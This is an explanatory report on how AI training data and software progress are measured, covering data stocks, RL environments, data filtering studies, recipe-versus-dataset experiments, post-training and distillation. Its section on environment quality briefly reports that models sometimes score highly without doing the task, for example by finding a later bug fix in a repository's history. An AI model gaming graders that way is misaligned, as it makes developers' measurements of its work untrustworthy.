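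The raw totals are larger and depend on what is included. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains about 130 trillion tokens and the web indexed by search engines about 510 trillion. Social media and private messages would bring the total to around 3,000 trillion, but they doubt that developers could use much of the added text, because of privacy law and because competing companies hold it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a similar figure for Common Crawl, over 100 trillion tokens, and says typical training datasets contain 200 billion to 20 trillion.

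The date when the text runs out also depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training data. The median projected date was 2028 with the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters, 2027 with five times as many tokens per parameter, and 2025 with 100 times as many.

### Data that developers make

Much of the newer training data doesn't come from the web, and token counts are even less informative for this data. Models can produce text in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. A developer could double its token count by adding such text without improving the model, and might even make it worse. Generated text has been much more useful in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

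Text that experts write to order, by contrast, is valuable but adds little to a token count. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people writing 40 words a minute, eight hours a day, would produce 70 trillion words in a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Any realistic number of hired doctors or programmers will write only a tiny share of a model's training tokens, even if the model learns skills from their examples that it doesn't learn from web pages.

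Reinforcement learning environments are even harder to count. An environment is a setting in which a model can act, such as a code repository, a copy of a travel website or a spreadsheet program. Each task in an environment has an instruction, such as to fix a bug, and a grader, often a program, that scores each attempt. For *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments*, Barber and Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use environments.

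The model generates the text it learns from only when it tries the task. Suppose the stored data, which is the instruction and tests, takes up 2,000 tokens, and the model makes 64 attempts of 20,000 tokens each. The model then generates 1.28 million tokens, and longer reasoning would raise that number. The number of generated tokens therefore reflects how much compute the developer used on the task as much as it reflects the data.

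Counting environments or tasks instead doesn't solve the problem. People in the industry use the two words inconsistently, and a copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks while a coding environment often has only one. A task's value also depends on the model, since the same task can be too hard for a weak model and too easy for a strong one. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the training procedure has no better attempt to reinforce, and the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reaches about 70%.

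The quality of environments varies just as much. Models sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding a programmer's later fix in a repository's history. Interviewees named resistance to such cheating as the most important feature of a good environment. One researcher said that many environments are useless because they rely on buggy copies of websites.

### Spending as a substitute

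Money could serve as a common unit for web text, expert answers and environments. According to Epoch AI, Surge AI, which supplies human-made training data, had revenue of over $1 billion as of August 2025. Epoch AI also puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's data-related spending in the billions. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments within a year. Developers still spend far more on compute. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development in 2026 was about $19 billion.

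Spending is a poor measure of the quantity of training data because prices vary widely. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, but a complex programming task can cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Developers pay four to five times as much for exclusive access, so two companies can spend very different amounts on identical data. Prices also change over time, and tasks, unlike chips, have no published specifications for converting spending into a quantity.

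Spending also leaves out data that developers get for free or make themselves. Web text costs little to collect, although preparing it can be expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that IBM spent $4 million of the $10 million budget for its Granite 3 8B model on processing data. Another developer, Writer, reported spending $7–8 million on compute and research for its model, with no separate amount for data. Writer must have obtained and prepared data too, so the difference between the two reports is probably due partly to accounting.

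A founder told Barber and Denain that developers were building substantially more of their environments in-house, partly to keep their priorities secret. The costs of that work appear as salaries. The coding company Cursor can make tasks from its own users' activity. When a developer generates synthetic text, the cost appears as compute spending. Some large payments also add no data. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, which is comparable to the sum it had discussed spending on environments.

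Even an accurate data budget would not show how closely data and compute depend on each other. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute per reinforcement learning task. A bad task that costs $200 can therefore waste $2,400 of compute, twelve times its price.

### What developers disclose

Researchers have no good way to measure training data from outside, so they depend on what developers choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues assessed the leading models of 13 companies. The companies averaged 15% on the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. This was the lowest average for any major topic, and eight companies scored zero on it. They averaged 31% on how they acquired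 their data. Only IBM named the sources of its licensed data, although many developers have signed licensing agreements.

| Disclosed | Models |
|---|---|
| Dataset size and compute of the final training run | IBM's Granite 3.3, Writer's Palmyra X5 |
| Dataset size only | Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1, Meta's Llama 4 |
| Neither | AI21 Labs' Jamba 1.6, Amazon's Nova Premier, Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Midjourney V7, Mistral Medium 3, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 3 |

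More of these companies disclosed the size of their dataset than the compute used in their final training run, but compute is still easier to track because outsiders can estimate it from physical evidence.

The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Harder questions probably explain part of the fall, since only nine stayed the same, but companies also cooperated less. Seven submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data.

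Developers who release their models' parameters usually publish a token count but little else about the data. In *What Carries Forward?*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) examined 41 such releases and found that 37 disclosed the size of the dataset, but only three adequately described its mix of subjects and only two its mix of languages. When they compared each release with the previous one in its series, they found that disclosure got worse in 11 cases and better in six. Meta's report on the first Llama model listed its data sources and the share of each, but reports on later versions gave only general descriptions or broad categories.

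### Copying and combining data

At 0.2 to 0.5 tokens per byte, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens takes up 30 to 75 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Copying it leaves no trace visible to outsiders, and the owner still has the original, so any number of developers can train on it at once.

Datasets are also harder to add up than chips because they can overlap. Two data centers with 10,000 chips each have 20,000 chips in total, but two companies with 10 trillion unique tokens each may have anywhere from 10 trillion to 20 trillion between them, depending on how many of the same web pages they collected. Even an outsider who knew the size of every company's dataset couldn't calculate how much data a merger or data-sharing deal would add without comparing the files.

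Sales records would help only a little. A company can sell the same environment to several developers, and sellers told Barber and Denain that they often don't know how their customers use it. One customer may run reinforcement learning in the environment, while another may save successful attempts as examples for fine-tuning, creating a new dataset that sales records don't include.

A trained model keeps some evidence of its data. Ul Islam and Zaman note that researchers have recovered passages of training text, including personal information, from models' outputs. A recovered passage can show that the developer trained on a particular text, but not how large the dataset was or where the developer got its copy.

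## Data quality and the division of credit between data and methods

Two datasets with the same number of tokens can produce very different models. Researchers call this difference data quality, and it has no unit of its own. They measure it by training a model on each dataset with the same method and compute, then comparing the models' performance. By repeating this at several levels of compute, they can express the difference as a compute-equivalent gain, as they do for improvements in methods.

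Loss on the training text doesn't measure data quality, because text that is easy to predict gives a low loss. A model trained only on weather bulletins would predict them almost perfectly but be useful for little else. Researchers therefore test every model on the same outside text or benchmarks, so their measure of quality depends partly on which test they choose.

*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes adding explicit parameters for data quality to the Chinchilla scaling law. The simplest way would be to multiply the number of tokens by a factor Q, so that the data term becomes B / (QD)^β. Each token of a dataset with Q = 2 would then count as two tokens of the reference dataset. An analyst has to train models and find the value of Q that fits their losses, because Q can't be worked out by inspecting the text. Q therefore restates the measured effect. Using a single Q also assumes that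 a dataset's advantage is the same for every task and at every scale, and experiments contradict both assumptions.

### Quality depends on the task

It is hard to say whether a mathematical proof, a poem or a news article is the better training text without knowing what the model is for. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers at Apple tested how much this matters by selecting web pages that resemble the questions in a set of benchmarks. A program converts the benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It then ranks the documents by their similarity to each question, and a document's score is its best rank across all the questions. The researchers train a small classifier to recognize the top tenth of the sample, use it to score the whole collection, and keep the highest-scoring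 10% of tokens. They took the questions from the benchmarks' training sets, not from the test questions used to evaluate the models.

They trained 53 models on each dataset, over 500 in all, using between 6 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. On a collection of 24 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, their selection had a gain of 1.8× over a strong existing filter and 4.7× over no filter. On another collection, Nemotron-CC, it had gains of 2.5× and 2.8× over two existing filters and again 4.7× over none. The 4.7× is an average over ten benchmarks, and the gains on single benchmarks differ almost sixfold:

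| Benchmark | What it tests | Gain over unfiltered Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 10.4× |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 9.5× |
| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 5.2× |
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 2.8× |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 1.8× |

The researchers suggest that data selection works best when the useful information is concentrated in particular documents, as scientific facts are, and less well for skills like interpreting pronouns, which almost any text gives some practice in.

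Data chosen for one task can be bad for another. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most likely continuation of a passage. A model with 7 billion parameters trained on pages selected to resemble HellaSwag scored 61.5% on that test but only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. When the pages were selected to resemble MMLU instead, the scores were 50.8% on HellaSwag and 53.0% on MMLU. Both models trained on the same number of tokens from the same collection.

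The same thing happened with broader targets. In longer training runs, models trained on data selected for the ten main benchmarks averaged 66.5 on those ten, against 64.8 for the existing filter. On 39 other benchmarks, they scored 44.2, against 46.3 for the existing filter. Two of the filters produced models with nearly identical scores but had only 32% of the documents they kept in common.

### Quality depends on scale

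*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* also compares four levels of strictness. Keeping only the top 3% of tokens was best below about 10^21 FLOP, and keeping 10% was best around 10^22. The fitted curves put the best level at 30% beyond 10^23. The researchers summarize the trend as

F = 4 × 10^(−5) × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is training compute. Ten times the compute therefore means keeping about 1.8 times as much text. Their explanation is that a small model needs carefully selected text, while a larger one can learn from text that is noisier but more varied.

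The 30% figure is an extrapolation, since the largest runs used to fit the curves were 6 × 10^21 FLOP. If the formula held much further, F would reach 100% at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The researchers had no runs near that limit and warn that another curve might fit better there. They also found a much more gradual shift when they kept the model's size fixed and trained it for longer, which is closer to what many developers do.

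These experiments assume that the developer never runs short of text. But the top 10% of Nemotron-CC is only 630 billion tokens, and production models often train on more than 15 trillion. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) studies the opposite situation, in which text is scarce and compute is plentiful. It defines the value of a dataset as the lowest loss that any model of any size can reach with it, after any number of passes through the data.

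The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter, which required a few common English words, kept 50.4% of the tokens. The strictest, a standard filter called DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1%. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version and measured their average loss on three other collections of text, two of them educational or textbook-like.

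The unfiltered sample gave the worst results of the six with little compute but the best with enough compute. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version, but the smallest model's results on unfiltered text showed no sign of catching up with its results on four of the five filtered versions. The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison for that filter with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text, and the unfiltered sample still gave better results.

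They then deliberately added two kinds of junk, random strings of letters and extra web pages with the words in random order. The random strings barely harmed larger models, and the scrambled pages even helped them. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, which a large enough model can apparently use.

Text that is wrong should do more damage than text that is merely poor. Mohri and colleagues describe when filtering helps using a simple model, in which a prediction is a vote among similar training examples. If p is the share of the vote for the right answer, filtering lowers the loss by

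−ln(p + (1 − p) × r)

where r is the fraction of wrong examples that the filter keeps divided by the fraction of right ones it keeps. The filter helps only if r is below 1. If p is 0.9 and the filter keeps 5% of wrong examples and 10% of right ones, r is 0.5 and the loss falls by 0.05. Even a perfect filter could lower it by only 0.11, because most of the examples were already right. Common Crawl may often be like this. When Mohri and colleagues had a language model check pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one.

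The larger the collection of web text, the far more training it takes before a model trained on unfiltered text outperforms one trained on filtered text. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this took about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. To estimate when a developer with all of Common Crawl should stop filtering, Mohri and colleagues extended the trend to the 240 trillion tokens of their full collection. They predicted that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Two ways of extrapolating agree on the number, but both start from samples at most 1/24,000 the size of the full collection. The small samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full collection, and the experiments leave out post-training.

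The two studies are compatible. A developer with limited compute can't train on everything, so every poor page takes the place of a better one. When compute is plentiful and text is scarce, filtering throws away information that a large model could have used. Any estimate of the gain from better data therefore needs to specify the task, the amount of compute and the supply of text.

### Millidge's argument

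Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2025 that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is data progress, and that forecasters should model compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs. In his view, few recent changes to methods had a large effect. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and better training stages between pretraining and post-training, and both depend heavily on the right data.

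His main example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 models with Meta's older Llama 2. He considers their architectures and training setups practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which was larger and much closer to the skills that developers measure. He also expects that a model the size of GPT-4, trained on the kind of data used for GPT-3, would do substantially worse than GPT-4 on every benchmark, even with as many tokens. Nobody released such a model, so the contribution of data is easy to miss.

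Millidge compares the trend to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the 20th century. A student who has prepared for an exam since early childhood will beat an equally able one who has never seen such questions. Qwen3, which was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, would have the same advantage over Llama 2 on benchmarks. He suspects that Llama 2 would still do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no benchmark tests. If he is right, benchmarks overstate progress in general ability. In the Apple experiments, data selected for ten benchmarks lowered scores on 39 others, which is a mild version of this problem under controlled conditions. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks the problem should make people only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, because models do generalize to some extent beyond the tests.

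The comparison between Qwen3 and Llama 2 is uncontrolled. Qwen3 was trained on more tokens, which takes more compute for a model of a given size, so part of its advantage comes from scale. The two models' post-training also differs. Millidge wrote mainly from experience and said he had no detailed evidence. He also saw signs that methods were starting to matter more, including the Muon optimizer and new architectures from DeepSeek and Google.

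His argument also applies better to some estimates of software progress than to others. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7× a year for 2012–2023 is based on perplexity on fixed collections of text, which better training data improves only slightly, as Byrnes points out in the discussion of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Data is a more natural explanation for fast progress on benchmarks. Ho calls Millidge's argument the best he knows for data accounting for the bulk of software progress, and finds it hard to see how architecture alone could explain his own guess of 10× a year. That rate would imply a gain of about a million-fold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs. But some studies tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on another model's outputs and still found very fast progress, so Ho isn't convinced that data accounts for most of it.

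In *The sample efficiency black hole*, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel infers that data must be driving most of the progress, because open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface, but not its training tricks. The inference is weak, because methods also spread through papers and researchers who change jobs, and some competitors may have found similar tricks themselves.

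Comparing published models rarely settles such disputes. A critic of Byrnes's post pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the HellaSwag scores of two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with roughly a tenth of the compute. The critic presented this as a large gain that didn't come from synthetic data or from targeting benchmarks. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training collection had 2.1 terabytes of books, while the collection used for the other two had about 0.1 terabytes. Better methods at DeepMind could also explain the gap, and the published scores are consistent with both explanations.

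### Training every recipe on every dataset

Millidge proposed a direct test, training old and new methods on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han's 3.7× gain for methods, reported in 2026, comes from a pretraining experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe (architecture, optimizer and settings) and a public dataset. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection that a classifier selected from the web.

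They trained models at five levels of compute from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each level they varied the model's size to find the best split between parameters and tokens. Every run used the same tokenizer and maximum text length. They trained at least three copies of each model used for the compute curves. At 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP they also trained one model for each of the 49 combinations of recipe and dataset. They scored every model on the same ten benchmarks.

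| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10^19 FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Dataset only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Both together | About 15× | 1.57× |

Patel and Han describe the gain from data as 3.24 times the gain from recipes, which is the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7. This ratio would change with the number of years covered, even if both annual rates stayed the same. On a logarithmic scale, the gain from data was about 1.9 times as large.

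A bigger problem for any division of credit is that the separate gains multiply to about 44×, but the combined gain was only 15×. Random error is unlikely to explain the gap. The combined rate has an error range of 1.49× to 1.65× a year, or 11× to 20× over six years, but even the low ends of the two separate ranges multiply to 26×. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they looked only at methods.

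If both separate gains are measured from the 2019 combination, each change's share of the credit depends on which comes first. If the developer switches to the new dataset first, it yields a 12× gain and the new recipe adds only another 1.25×, since 12 × 1.25 = 15. If the new recipe comes first, it yields 3.7× and the dataset adds about 4.1×. The Shapley value averages each change's contribution across the two orders.

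| Order of changes | Gain credited to data | Gain credited to recipe | Data's share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset first | 12× | 1.25× | 92% |
| Recipe first | 4.1× | 3.7× | 52% |
| Shapley average | 7.0× | 2.15× | 72% |

Data gets at least half the credit in either order, which supports Millidge's view for models of this size. But the result doesn't give a single correct percentage for data's share. An analyst also can't multiply the 12× for data from this experiment by an estimate for methods from another and treat the product as total software progress.

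The shortfall does not necessarily contradict Patel and Han's conclusion that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They base that conclusion on benchmark scores for the 49 combinations, where adding one effect for the recipe and one for the dataset explains 88% of the variation. Two improvements can add their full number of points and still save less compute than the product of their separate savings, if scores fall more and more steeply as compute is cut. The remaining 12% of the variation might also be concentrated among the newest combinations, and with a single run of each, it is hard to separate a real interaction from noise.

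Some individual results show how much the choice of test matters. The Pile, a dataset drawn from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think its variety was of little use on ten tests written in ordinary English, and that the Pile would do better than OpenWebText at larger scales because it is much bigger. GPT-NeoX, one of the newer recipes, did worse than GPT-2 at 10^19 FLOP but better with less compute, which may be noise.

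They are also cautious about applying their numbers to frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit most from careful data selection, and the filtering studies found the same pattern. Improvements in methods probably matter more at large scale. Many of them make it possible to use more compute by preventing training from failing or running out of memory as models grow, and an experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't detect that benefit. Both effects would shift credit from data to methods at the frontier, though no experiment has measured by how much.

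Other omissions could shift the balance back. Patel and Han compared different selections from the public web but didn't test expert-written or synthetic text, including text from stronger models. They also left out post-training, which they believe produced many of the last two years' gains. Their combined rate of 1.57× a year is about half the usual estimate of 3×, and they attribute the difference to these omissions, the small scale and the choice of benchmarks. They think the true uncertainty for recipes is larger than their error ranges, because they could tune only a few settings.

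Gains credited to data can also come from better methods. Much of UltraFineWeb's quality comes from a classifier, and someone had to invent the procedure for training that classifier. One commenter on Byrnes's post would count all gains from synthetic data as algorithmic, and cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Better algorithms produced those games, but the games were also its training data. An experiment can measure the effect of swapping one dataset for another, but whether that effect counts as progress in data or in methods depends on how the two are defined.

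### What nanochat's cost saving consists of

Byrnes's breakdown of the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 also gives data the largest share, but the split rests mostly on judgment. Only the total comes from training runs, which took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for GPT-2 and 3.04 hours on eight H100s for nanochat.

| Factor | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | A general price trend of 30% a year over seven years |
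| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Byrnes's estimate |
| Engineering optimizations | 2.5× | Byrnes's estimate |
| Better data | 8× | Byrnes's estimate |

The hardware factor is based on data, but not on data from these two runs. It assumes growth of 30% a year for seven years (1.3^7, or about 6.3). Using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% a year for the last three years would raise the factor to about 9.4 and leave 64× for everything else instead of 100×. Byrnes adds that newer chips may also suit Transformers better in ways that peak speed doesn't measure.

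The other three numbers are guesses, and their product has to equal the part of the total improvement that hardware doesn't explain. If engineering contributed 5× instead of 2.5×, for example, data could have contributed only 4×. Byrnes offered the breakdown as a check that his broader account was plausible, and it works as one, but it isn't evidence that data contributed 8×. He gave data a large factor because GPT-2 was trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat was trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational pages, and the target was a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks.

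Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025) has since measured one effect of data directly. Its leaderboard records how long each version takes to beat GPT-2's score. In February 2026, switching to 8-bit arithmetic with a slightly larger model and then training on larger batches of text cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.76, a gain of 1.10×. In March, switching the dataset from FineWeb-Edu to Nvidia's ClimbMix cut it to 2.02 hours, a further gain of 1.37×. At the same hourly price, a run now costs about $48. ClimbMix replaced a dataset that was already good, so the 1.37× doesn't test the 8×.

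Patel and Han's experiment comes closer, because it also starts from GPT-2's recipe and an open copy of its data, and nanochat's run of about 4 × 10^19 FLOP is only four times the size of their largest. Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data multiply to 40×. That is close to the 44× Patel and Han would get by multiplying their separate gains, but well above the 15× they measured for both changes together. If 15× were right for nanochat, hardware and engineering would have to account for 40× instead of 15×. The comparison is rough, since nanochat uses some newer methods, such as Muon, and a different set of benchmarks. A direct test would be to train nanochat on the open copy of GPT-2's data. If the 8× for data is right, the January version would need about eight times as long to reach the same score, and the run would cost less than $600.

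## Gains from post-training, distillation and cheaper inference

Patel and Han left post-training out of their experiment, and most estimates of software progress capture little of it. These estimates relate a model's results to the compute used in pretraining, so they miss improvements that a developer makes afterward with little extra compute. They also understate the compute needed to produce distilled models, because a distilled model learns from a stronger model's outputs and analysts rarely count the stronger model's training. The estimates also leave out the compute a model uses to answer questions, which affects both the price and the quality of the answers.

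### Techniques added after pretraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain et al., 2023) was an early attempt to compare post-training techniques by converting their benefits into compute-equivalent gains. It includes no new experiments, so most of its figures are lower bounds taken from other papers. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20×.

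| Technique | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20× on facts, math and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9× on many benchmarks | None | 10× |
| Generating 100 answers and choosing one with a second model | Over 26× on a math benchmark | 0.05% | 200× |
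| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10× on several benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many other language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Epoch AI later put the usual gain from a single technique at 5× to 30×. The one-time compute needed to add a technique was typically less than 1% of the original training compute, so a record of training compute would barely change.

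The gains can't simply be multiplied together, because they come from different tasks and models. A calculator helps with arithmetic but does little for translation, whereas more pretraining helps with almost everything. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single figure and didn't know how the gains would change with scale or how large the combined gains could become.

### Reasoning models

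The largest post-training change since then has been the use of reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much pretraining compute this change was worth. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models to their pretraining compute. They used the curve to estimate how much compute a GPT model would need to match o1's score, then divided that by the compute of GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on.

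On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1's reasoning training gave a gain of about 9×. Gains on other benchmarks and model pairs ranged from 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of about 10×. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. Even if o1's reasoning training had added the full 20%, its gain on GPQA Diamond would still be 9 / 1.2, or about 7.5×.

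Their curve probably understates the gain. Newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve relates their improvement to compute alone. It therefore overstates the effect of extra compute, which lowers the estimate of how much compute GPT-4o would have needed. The pairings are uncertain too. The estimate for Anthropic's models assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with some reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

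About 10% of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. Models improved a lot on competition mathematics but hardly at all on guessing where a photograph was taken. A program can check answers in mathematics, which makes it easy to train on and to turn into a benchmark. The 10× figure may therefore overstate the gain on ordinary work, where answers are harder to check.

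### Why there is no reliable trend for post-training

A tenfold gain from one invention does not show how fast post-training improves each year. Epoch AI's survey of software progress found only one published annual rate for post-training, Anthropic's figure of 3×. It comes from a footnote to the company's safety policy, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The footnote multiplies 4.2× a year for compute, 2.8× for algorithms and 3× for post-training to get total growth of about 35× a year. Anthropic calls the 3× an "informal estimate" and does not explain how it was derived.

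Anthropic's own *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did not rely on that number. It required a full round of safety testing when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of post-training improvements had accumulated. Anthropic said it used calendar time for the second condition because it had no metric for the effect of those improvements. At 3× a year, six months of improvements would amount to about 1.7×.

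Outsiders can't calculate the rate of algorithmic progress in reinforcement learning because they don't know how much compute developers use for it. Suppose a company's new reasoning model gets the same benchmark scores as its old one would have with 20 times as much reinforcement learning compute. With the same scores, the company's methods could have become twice as efficient if it used 10 times as much compute, or ten times as efficient if it only doubled the compute.

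The few published figures suggest that reinforcement learning compute has grown too fast to ignore. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI's reinforcement learning compute rose more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI's rose by a similar factor between Grok 3 and Grok 4. If a developer started at 3.75% and made two tenfold increases, it would use almost four times as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, if its pretraining compute stayed the same.

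Capabilities also began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. Better methods and more reinforcement learning compute probably both helped, but nobody outside the AI companies can say how much each contributed.

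### How reinforcement learning scales

If reinforcement learning followed a known scaling law, analysts could at least estimate what a given amount of it should achieve. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for one, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems. The share of problems the model solved followed

R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

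R0 is the share of problems the model solves before reinforcement learning, A is the ceiling that share approaches, and C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, if R0 is 0.2, A is 0.6 and B is 1, the model solves 40% of the problems at C_mid, about 56% with ten times that compute and about 60% with a hundred times.

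Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run, and its forecast closely matched the second half.

The ceiling depends on the method, so a compute-equivalent gain is not always defined. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. No amount of compute would let the less precise version solve 55% of the problems, so the gain is undefined at that level. Other changes, such as the order of the training problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings and did worse in long ones. Khatri and colleagues measured compute in chip-hours, so their efficiency gains include time saved by keeping chips busy.

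Each curve holds for one model and one set of problems, and a general law may not exist. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Google DeepMind, covers small agents playing two video games. The usual measure, the average score per game, didn't extrapolate well to larger runs. A rating based on how often one agent outscored another rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and gave good forecasts for runs up to 100 times larger. But in one of the games, the best model size did not always increase with compute, and Zheng and colleagues argue that scaling laws won't exist for every environment. They note that recent work on language models, including that of Khatri and colleagues, deals with quantities specific to one kind of task. These studies also don't supply the compute figures needed for a historical trend.

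### Who pays for the teacher

In the original form of distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to every possible word, which carry more information than the correct word alone. For example, after "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", Google's language model BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to many other sensible words, and the student learns from all of them. The term "distillation" now also covers training on a teacher's written answers.

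In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) describe a student model with half of BERT's layers and 40% fewer parameters. It scored 77.0 on a collection of language tests, or 97% of BERT's 79.5. Epoch AI estimates that training the student took about 3% of the compute used to train BERT.

If training BERT took 100 units of compute, DistilBERT took 3, an apparent gain of 33×. But DistilBERT could not exist without BERT. A developer starting with neither would have to spend 103 units to get the student, slightly more than BERT alone. The cost per student falls if the developer makes several students from one teacher:

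| What the analyst counts | Compute per student | Apparent gain over BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The student only | 3 | 33× |
| Teacher and 1 student | 103 | 0.97× |
| Teacher and 2 students | 53 | 1.9× |
| Teacher and 10 students | 13 | 7.7× |
| Teacher and 100 students | 4 | 25× |

Even the 3 units may be too low. The teacher has to process the training text to produce its probabilities, which takes about a third as much compute per parameter as training. Since the teacher has 110 million parameters and the student has 66 million, this adds 56% to the student's compute. If the 3% excludes the teacher's compute, the true figure is closer to 5%. The 33× also comes from comparing two unequal models. BERT might have reached a score of 77.0 with much less than its full training compute, and that smaller amount would be the right one to compare with DistilBERT's.

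The right row of the table depends on the question. For a company that can already use someone else's teacher, the relevant figure is the student's compute. An estimate of the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time has to include the teacher's as well. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates the case where a teacher already exists from the case where one still needs training. It finds that when the teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student.

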